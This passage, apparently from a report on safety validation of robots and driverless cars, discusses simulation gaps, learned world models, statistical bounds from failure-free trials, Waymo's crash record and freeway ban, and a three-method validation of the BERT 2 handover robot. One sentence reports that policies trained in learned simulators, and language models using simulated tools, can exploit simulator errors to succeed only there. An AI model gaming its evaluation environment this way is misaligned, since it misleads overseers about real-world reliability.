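The simulation gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in reality for the same case. Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes:

- The starting conditions may differ, for example because GPS error puts the real car in a slightly different place.
- The physics may differ. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope.
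- The sensors may receive different data. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and the simulated camera saw computer graphics.
- The timing may differ. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, and on the track a person set off the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

Their comparison could not measure errors in modelling people, because the dummy was programmed to move like the simulated pedestrian. Even perfect agreement between the two would not have shown that either moved like a person. The BERT 2 simulator had a similar weakness because it used a simplified model of a person, and its designers also assumed perfect sensors.

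Whether a gap between simulation and reality matters depends on what is being tested. A simple model of how a car handles may be good enough for testing gentle braking but not swerving on a wet road. Steimle and colleagues therefore call a simulation "sufficiently valid" only for a stated purpose. They add that experts still commonly judge this by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, which provides little objective evidence. Testers can get better evidence by running the same cases in simulation and in reality, then estimating the gap and correcting for it statistically.

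### Simulators learned from video

Building a realistic simulator by hand can take months, and cloth, liquids and people are especially hard to model. Researchers have therefore started to use neural networks, called world models, that learn from video. A world model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The robot's control program, or policy, responds to those images with its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI use the same term for mathematical descriptions of the world, but nobody has written down the physics in the learned models or proved anything about it.

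In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked a simulator of this kind against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The simulator accurately ranked eight policies on five tasks. The team then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and the simulator predicted which changes would most reduce one policy's success rate. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

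The team also looked for dangerous behaviour. When they told the simulated robot "Quick, grab the red block!", its gripper touched a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when they recreated the scenes with real props. Searching for unsafe behaviour may be the best current use of learned simulators in safety work, since a false alarm wastes only one careful real trial.

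*RoboWorld* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.989, between its simulated results for eight policies and their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The simulated comparison took 100 hours of processing on one type of graphics chip.

But a high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed in 50, 60 and 70 percent of real trials, and a simulator gives them 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is 1, although every estimate is 20 points too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were slightly higher in simulation than in reality and argues that such a bias doesn't matter for choosing between policies. That seems right, but the decision to release a robot depends on how often it actually fails. Testers can't correct the bias by subtracting a standard amount, because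 some simulators overestimate success and others underestimate it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that its simulator made tasks too easy, whereas the Gemini Robotics Team's simulator predicted success rates that were too low.

World models have a more worrying bias towards showing success, probably because their training videos mostly show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions said a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a video of the robot lifting it.

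*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven world models reproduced failures. Its main reference was a conventional simulator, so the results measure agreement with another simulation, not with reality. The best world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, compared with 0.942 between two runs of the simulator. These correlations compared policies within each task, while the RoboWorld figure pooled many tasks, which may explain part of the difference between them.

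The team also looked at small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95 percent of the predictions understated the effect. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, where people most need to know when a reliable system becomes unreliable.

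Training can reduce the bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a conventional simulator. Its baseline models had often shown robots completing a task after a failed grasp. But a more pessimistic world model isn't necessarily more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) labelled a whole set of altered runs as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. This made the model less optimistic, but it was worse at telling success from failure than a model repaired more carefully.

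Learned simulators can also make physically strange errors. In the Gemini Robotics Team's simulator, an object sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Its runs lasted only eight seconds, too short for many household tasks. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a policy trained inside a learned simulator may exploit the simulator's errors and so succeed only there. A simulator that matches real-world results for familiar policies therefore isn't guaranteed to match them for a new one. Language models can exploit errors in simulated tools in the same way.

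All these measurements come from robots that handle objects. For cars, the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes GAIA-3, a driving world model whose intended uses include testing policies. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates what the car's sensors would detect while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics. With this division, the learned model shouldn't be able to turn a collision into a near miss, but it could still show a pedestrian more clearly than a real camera would.

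## Trials and operation in the real world

Trials on real roads have no simulation gap, because the cameras, weather and pedestrians are all real. But they are slow, and a good system seldom fails in them, so testers often have to decide how much a record with no failures proves.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot has the same unknown probability p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean record became too unlikely to believe. The usual threshold is 5 percent:

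(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 trials. For ten trials, the exact equation gives 26 percent, so ten perfect handovers are compatible with a robot that fails one time in four. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

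This bound means that a robot with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 3/n. That probability also depends on what the engineers had good reason to believe beforehand, which a method called conservative Bayesian inference takes into account.

The trials also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to notice every failure. A thousand handovers to the same trained colleague provide little evidence of how the robot behaves with strangers.

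### How many miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

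That is the best case, since real cars will have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate accurately, or to show that they improve on human drivers.

| What the driving should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
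| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower (with an 80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles follow from the number of deaths needed. With x deaths, the estimated rate is uncertain by a fraction of about 1.96/√x, so an accuracy of 20 percent requires 96 deaths. The safer the cars are, the farther they have to drive before there are 96 deaths. Small improvements are even harder to detect. If the cars' death rate were only 5 percent below the human one, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes in the meantime; in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

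Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show through test driving alone, before release, that their cars would cause fewer deaths. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so test driving could provide evidence about them, though perhaps not with a fleet of the size that existed then. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

### Ultra-high reliability

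Fatal car crashes are frequent compared with the failures that aircraft designers have to rule out. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption they considered unreasonable. To demonstrate such a rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

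In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined several ways to shorten the wait for a failure. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running together would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

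Engineers might instead fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at the first data point and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth bug. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

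Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. This is probably because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

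Another possible shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers can make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

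A team could easily miss joint failures in testing. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of containing no joint failure. If the testers then assumed the versions failed independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate. To avoid that assumption, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

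Ultra-reliable software may exist even if testers can't demonstrate that it is ultra-reliable. The argument is also weaker for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control computers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

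In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper about 20 years after writing it and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long tests on emulators feasible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. They explained that the reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the particular system and the evidence they can collect about it, correcting readers who thought they had proposed a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also regretted that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

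### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven far more miles than Kalra and Paddock thought practical before release, mostly by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent, or about three crashes instead of 58.

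Nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on the same trips, so Waymo's researchers construct a benchmark:

- They take police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates.
- They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways.
- They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.
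- They raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, that makes two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. Counting it as one crash would halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

The correction for unreported injuries accounts for only part of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction there is also 82 percent.

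Earlier studies had similar findings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models. The comparison with recent models partly answers the complaint that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones.

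Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares the cars with existing traffic rather than with careful drivers. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found a smaller reduction, 68 percent, in crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there, but its figures cover a different period and a different kind of crash, so both results may be right.

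The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate seems strong. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its total is very close to 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough to show that its cars' death rate is no higher than human drivers' only if there had been no deaths.

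### What more miles cannot fix

Some problems with road trials remain even after a very large number of miles. For example, safety rules restrict trials most where the danger is greatest. Developers usually begin with a trained operator at the wheel, who takes over when a crash looks likely. Engineers then have to reconstruct what the car would have done alone in the most informative moments of the trial.

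According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold state permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, and six have received permits to test without one. Permit holders together logged just over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years.

Nobody can stage fatal crashes with real people, so Waymo's researchers reconstructed past ones from Chandler, Arizona, and tested the company's driving software in them in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it is again limited by the gap between simulation and real driving.

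Software updates cause a different problem, because the car may no longer run the version that produced the record. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program becomes. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few for statistics. If a release drove ten million miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on its fatality rate, based on those miles alone, would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate. Miles from earlier releases are presumably still relevant, because most of the program stays the same, but it is hard to say how much. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, a researcher who has worked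 on statistical methods that allow for such changes writes that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

The conditions of use also change while the software stays the same. Companies expand to new cities, roads change, and other drivers get used to robot taxis. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that testers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. For example, the cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so the record provides little evidence about driving in snow. SFist (2026) reports that in May 2026 Waymo stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into areas flooded by rain.

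### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company took its cars off freeways and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update, as Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

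On 5 November, after freeway rides had resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

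The suspension doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. But anyone who took the 271 million miles as proof of general safety would have been wrong about freeways. A clean crash record wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because a car can drive among construction workers without hitting anyone.

More freeway miles would have helped less than one might expect, because for construction closures, n in the 3/n formula is the number of closures the cars meet, not the number of miles they drive. If cars met one closure every 100,000 miles, a hypothetical figure, ten million miles would include only 100 closures. Even if the cars handled every closure correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent per closure.

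The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but cars that run the same software share any weakness in it. The three incursions by Waymo cars into one closure are therefore closer to a single trial than to three. If three human drivers passed the same closure, one might make a mistake that the others avoid.

The earlier repairs evidently hadn't solved the problem. The department said that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Littlewood and Strigini described this situation, in which only long operation shows whether a fix has worked.

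### Evidence that comes too late

Operation in the real world exposes a system to combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test, an advantage no other source of evidence has. Waymo's engineers must have known that freeways have construction zones, but they may not have foreseen how the zones would combine with everything else on the road. Roads & Bridges reports that in some of the earlier incidents, the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. A simulator can reproduce such a combination, but only after somebody thinks of including it.

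Gathering evidence in real-world operation exposes people to the danger in the meantime. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die, on average, in the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. They recommended starting with pilot studies, under regulations that change as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options: release a system with limited confidence in its safety, don't release it, or set a lower requirement at first and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

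California's order shows how awkward the choice can be. It bars both driverless rides and driverless testing on freeways, although Waymo says it will continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The order protects construction workers. But Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problem before the restriction is lifted, and it can no longer collect the most direct evidence by running cars on California's freeways with nobody at the wheel.

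## One robot tested by all three methods

Waymo's road record and its simulated crashes measure different things, so comparing them can't show how well two methods agree. Webster and colleagues used a formal model, a simulator and human volunteers to estimate the same quantity, how often a handover by the robot BERT 2 succeeds.

They required at least 95 percent of handovers to succeed in a hypothetical factory, and at least 60 percent in a research laboratory. They began with this requirement because almost any fault would lower the success rate, and because a percentage shows how far apart two methods' results are. Two methods could both give the result "safe" even if their models differed a great deal.

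The success rate mainly measures usefulness. When BERT 2 does not let go, the handover fails but nobody gets hurt. The other requirements, such as keeping the hand slow near a person, relate more to safety.

The robot's gaze, location and pressure checks are all approximate. A motion-tracking system follows the person's hand and head, but not their eyes. The robot detects a pull by measuring small changes in the position of its fingers.

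Webster and colleagues limited the study to what they called typical use, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed. They started with the cheaper methods to learn as much as possible before paying for trials.

### A first answer of almost 100 percent

The team wrote the formal model by hand for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. Its nine modules run side by side: four for the person, four for the robot and its sensors, and a clock. The team had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each reading would be right 95 percent of the time. PRISM then calculated that a handover succeeds with a probability of 0.999995.

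That figure is higher than the sensors' accuracy alone would suggest because the modelled robot could try again. If three sensors are each right 95 percent of the time, all three are right together only 0.95³, or 86 percent, of the time. But when a sensor wrongly reported that the person wasn't ready, the robot waited and took another reading, and it gave up only after 100 seconds. If we assume, for simplicity, that it reads all three sensors afresh in each round, the chance of one round failing is about 0.14, and the chance of six failing in a row is 0.14⁶, or less than one in 100,000.

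Extra readings help this much only if each one has an independent chance of detecting a pull. A sensor that misses a gentle pull will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later, because the person is still pulling gently.

The real robot doesn't seem to have had a second chance. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list the steps of an earlier version of its control program. The program makes a single decision once all three readings have arrived, and if any reading is negative, it ends the handover without letting go. Webster and colleagues describe the task in the same way, so their first model conflicted with their own description of the robot, which they hadn't yet noticed. Judged by the formal result alone, BERT 2 was ready for use in a factory.

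### Dropped objects

The dropped objects in the first simulated runs revealed a weakness in the monitor for this requirement as well as in the formal model. The monitor started only when all three sensors were positive, so if the robot dropped the object before then, the monitor might never start and the run would not count as a failure. The team rewrote the monitor to start when the robot grasps the object and to keep checking that the object is touching the hand. With the new monitor, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

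The two methods now gave estimates of 100 and 80 percent. Before inviting any volunteers, the team had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and the robot dropped it three times. The fault was therefore real, but less common than in the simulator, where the rate was about 20 percent. Since both estimates were above 60 percent, and the lower one was evidently too pessimistic, the team decided that trials with people were worth the expense.

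### Ten volunteers

Ten adults, eight of whom worked or studied in robotics, each took the object from BERT 2 ten times. All ten received clear instructions and practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Seven needed more than three practice runs, so at least seven of the 48 practice handovers must have failed. The results exclude these failures, so they describe trained users rather than newcomers. In each test, the robot started in a random pose and the team turned the object to a random angle.

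Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The team went through the videos and sensor recordings to find out why the other 12 had failed:

- In seven, the robot didn't register the person's pull, which was gentler than usual.
- In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and placed it somewhere else, so the person's hand no longer seemed to be on it.
- In two, the robot dropped the object.

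### Tuning the simulator

The team then adjusted the simulator to match what they had seen. They replaced default values for weight, materials and the strength and speed of the joints with more realistic ones, which made the simulated robot drop the object less often. They made the simulated tracker misplace the object in 3.1 percent of readings, the rate they had observed. The recordings didn't show exactly how hard people had pulled, so the team lowered the weakest simulated pull by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1 newton, until the simulated robot missed about as many pulls as the real one had in the trials.

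| Outcome | Trials with volunteers | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful handover | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Robot dropped the object | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Pressure check missed the pull | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
| Location check missed the hand | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.3%) |
| Gaze check missed the person looking | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
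| Software crash | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |

The simulated faults add up to 62 in 61 failed runs, presumably because one run had two faults. The totals match better than the individual causes do because the tuned simulator had too few dropped objects and missed pulls but too many location errors, which partly cancelled out. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match in success rate makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is.

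The crash, which was new, happened in one run when the control program couldn't connect to the module that plans the robot's movements. The program had no instructions for dealing with this, so it stopped. If the real robot crashes at the same rate, one in 500, then 100 trials would have an 82 percent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of containing no crash. The heavy load on the computer running the simulation may have caused the crash, so the team couldn't tell whether the real robot ever crashes this way. They cautiously assumed that it does, at the simulator's observed rate. But one crash is weak evidence for any particular rate. By the 4.7/n rule for one failure, the true rate in the simulator could be almost 1 percent.

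### Correcting the formal model

The team first replaced their guesses about the sensors with the failure rates from the trials. The result hardly changed, because the modelled robot could still try again until it got a correct reading. This led them to discover that the model wrongly applied the failure rates, which they had measured per handover, to every reading. They changed the model so that each sensor takes one reading per handover, then added dropped objects and the crash.

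| Version of the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Sensor failure rates from the trials, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| One reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| Software crash added | 88.0% |

Allowing only one reading also halved the model's size, from 31,120 states to 15,614. The final version took about 40 seconds to build and less than a tenth of a second to check. By comparison, each simulated handover took 69 seconds, so 500 would take nearly ten hours on one computer.

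The final figure is easy to check by hand. A handover succeeds if the pressure check works, the location check works, the robot keeps hold of the object and the software doesn't crash:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

This matches PRISM's answer of 0.88038. For this requirement, the final model does little more than multiply four numbers, three from the trials and one from the simulator.

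### Agreement after fitting

The three methods gave success rates of 88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 percent. The team had fitted both models to the trials, so the models' agreement with the trials does not independently confirm the result. If only 70 of the 100 handovers had succeeded, the same procedure would have produced models that gave about 70 percent.

The exact match between the formal model and the trials is also partly a coincidence. Without the crash, which never happened in the trials, the model gives 88.2 percent. This figure is slightly too high because the model treats the two kinds of sensor failure as independent, so they occasionally occur in the same handover, though they never did in the trials. Including the crash happens to lower the result by about the right amount.

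Webster and colleagues accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. In the version published in a robotics journal in 2019, they reply that agreement with the two models "gives a higher level of confidence that the experimental results are correct". The agreement doesn't seem to justify that extra confidence. Suppose the ten volunteers were unusually good at handovers, and the rate for trained users in general is 75 percent. The fitted models would still have given 88 percent, so comparing them with the trials could not have revealed the problem.

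An earlier version of the paper, *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), makes the more modest claim that the agreement gives confidence in the formal model as an interpretation of the handover. That is easier to defend. The model with repeated readings stayed near 100 percent even with the measured failure rates, so reaching 88 percent required the right structure as well as the right numbers. The team also checked the model again after it reached 88.0 percent and found nothing more to improve. But many wrong models could pass the same test. A better test would be to predict a result, such as the success rate with a heavier object, before measuring it.

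### How precise is the success rate?

Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1. The 0.1 is only the spread of the three estimates, which the fitting had already brought close together, so it doesn't show that the true rate lies between 87.8 and 88.0.

The uncertainty from having only 100 trials is much larger. The team suggests calculating it in future work with the modified Wald method, a standard technique. For 88 successes in 100 trials, this method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 93 percent. The team also warns that such an interval accounts only for uncertainty from the limited number of tests, not for errors in the models. More simulated runs would narrow the simulator's interval but would not make the simulator more realistic.

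Even the interval of 80 to 93 percent is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 100 handovers were independent. Two volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures, and four had none. The team found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the ten tests, but people can differ in other ways, such as how gently they pull. Treating each volunteer's score as a single observation gives a rough interval of 78 to 98 percent.

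BERT 2 therefore clearly meets the 60 percent requirement for typical use. Webster and colleagues also conclude that it fails the 95 percent requirement. That is likely, but with only ten people it is less certain than a reader would infer from an error of 0.1.

### The other requirements

The team checked the remaining seven requirements with the same methods but didn't try to make the results agree.

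| Requirement | Trials: passed | Tuned simulator: passed | Formal model: probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Don't hand over if the person isn't ready | Never triggered | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| 3. Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| 4. Decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| 5. Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
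| 6. Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never triggered | Not modelled |

Requirement 2 has no recorded failures, but the evidence for it is very weak. The volunteers were ready every time, so the trials never tested it. The simulated person was always ready too. The simulation still checked the requirement 53 times because the monitor relied on the sensors to judge readiness, and in those runs a sensor wrongly reported that the person wasn't ready. These checks show that the robot holds on when its sensors report that the person isn't ready. The person in the formal model is never unready either, so there was almost nothing to prove. The earlier version of the paper mentions that PRISM proved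 this property trivially.

The dangerous error is for a sensor to report "ready" when the person isn't, because the robot may then drop a heavy object. Webster and colleagues recognise that they couldn't measure how often this happens, because no volunteer was ever unready, but they set the rate to zero in the final formal model. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had earlier simulated people who ignored the procedure. The robot passed all 121 checks of this requirement, but the simulator assumed perfect sensors. None of these tests combined an unready person with a faulty sensor.

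The results for requirement 3 differ because the methods counted different events as failures. In the trials, observers judged whether the person was ready, so the ten sensor errors counted as failures. The simulator's monitor relied on the sensors, so it recorded no failures. The formal model counted sensor errors, dropped objects and crashes.

The crash caused the only failures of requirements 4 and 5. The formal version of requirement 4 couldn't detect it because the team had translated "reaches a decision within a threshold of time" as "attempts to release the object within two seconds of all three sensors being positive". The crash happens before the sensors are read. For requirement 5, the formal result of 99.8 percent comes directly from the crash rate the team had put into the model.

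Requirements 6 to 8 depend on distances and speeds, which the formal model doesn't include. In the earlier version of the paper, the team added a simple variable for whether the person was too close. This let them check requirement 6, with a result of 92.5 percent, but tripled the number of states from 15,623 to 46,869. The journal version omits this result and treats the requirement as one the model can't check. The trials triggered requirement 6 only 25 times, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 11 percent.

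BERT 2 broke requirement 7 in 20 of 98 trials by moving too fast while returning to its starting position. Whether it did so probably depended on its pose when the return began. The same fault occurred in 63 of 500 simulated runs (13 percent, compared with 20 percent in the trials). The paper's text reports 78 violations in the trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also describes the violations as occasional.

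This may be the clearest case in the study of two methods supporting each other, since the team had tuned the simulator to match failed handovers, not speeding. Webster and colleagues recommend a simple remedy, a speed limit during the reset. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) describes a simulator for the same robot to which the developers had added joint speed limits.

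The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so the 500 simulation runs provided no evidence about requirement 8. Real people often came closer than that, and the robot passed all 90 checks. In earlier simulations by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, the robot had broken the same requirement in all 202 tests that checked it. More realistic speed limits in the later work may explain part of this difference. The 90 passes also depend on the robot's own measurements of speed and distance. Webster and colleagues write that, outside a demonstration like theirs, testers should use independent sensors.

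### Learning from disagreement

Webster and colleagues give three reasons the methods may disagree. The system model may be wrong, as it was when the formal model left out dropped objects. Someone may have translated a requirement badly, as happened with the word "ready". A tool may also have a bug or make rounding errors, though PRISM's rounding errors in this study were negligible, at around the sixteenth decimal place.

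The faults that the team found this way are a stronger result than the final agreement. The best example is the error about repeated readings, which the team found only because the trials gave a very different number from PRISM's, even though PRISM had calculated the consequences of the model correctly. They also learned that the simulated person stood too far away by comparing the simulator with real people. The crash came from running hundreds of realistic tests rather than from a comparison.

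These discoveries led the team to recommend, besides the speed limit, making the sensors less sensitive to sudden movements, improving the grip and adding ways for the software to recover from faults. They also published their models and recordings so others can look for errors the team missed.

Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of modelling work. However, cheap early methods can show where expensive trials are most needed. The researchers expect the approach to be more difficult for more complicated tasks, where the source of a disagreement may be hard to identify. For open-ended interactions with people, they suggest relying more on trials and real-world use.

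When a team runs out of money or computing power before the methods agree, Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest estimate as a shared lower bound. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92, 98 and 93 percent, all three support the statement that it is at least 92 percent.

This can be a sensible way to decide what to do next. The team reasoned similarly when they went ahead with the volunteers because 100 and 80 percent were both above 60. But even the lowest estimate is uncertain. If the 92 percent came from 100 trials, the true figure could be as low as 85. And if all three methods leave out the same danger, such as a person who isn't ready, all three estimates may be too high.

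## Statistical methods for combining real trials with other evidence

Once Webster and colleagues had tuned their simulator to match the trials of BERT 2, it could add little to what the trials had already shown. A tester can instead keep the simulator unchanged, measure its average error against a few real trials, and correct the results of many simulated trials by that amount. Another approach treats earlier verification as a reason to expect the system to be safe, and calculates how much real testing that expectation can replace.

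### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

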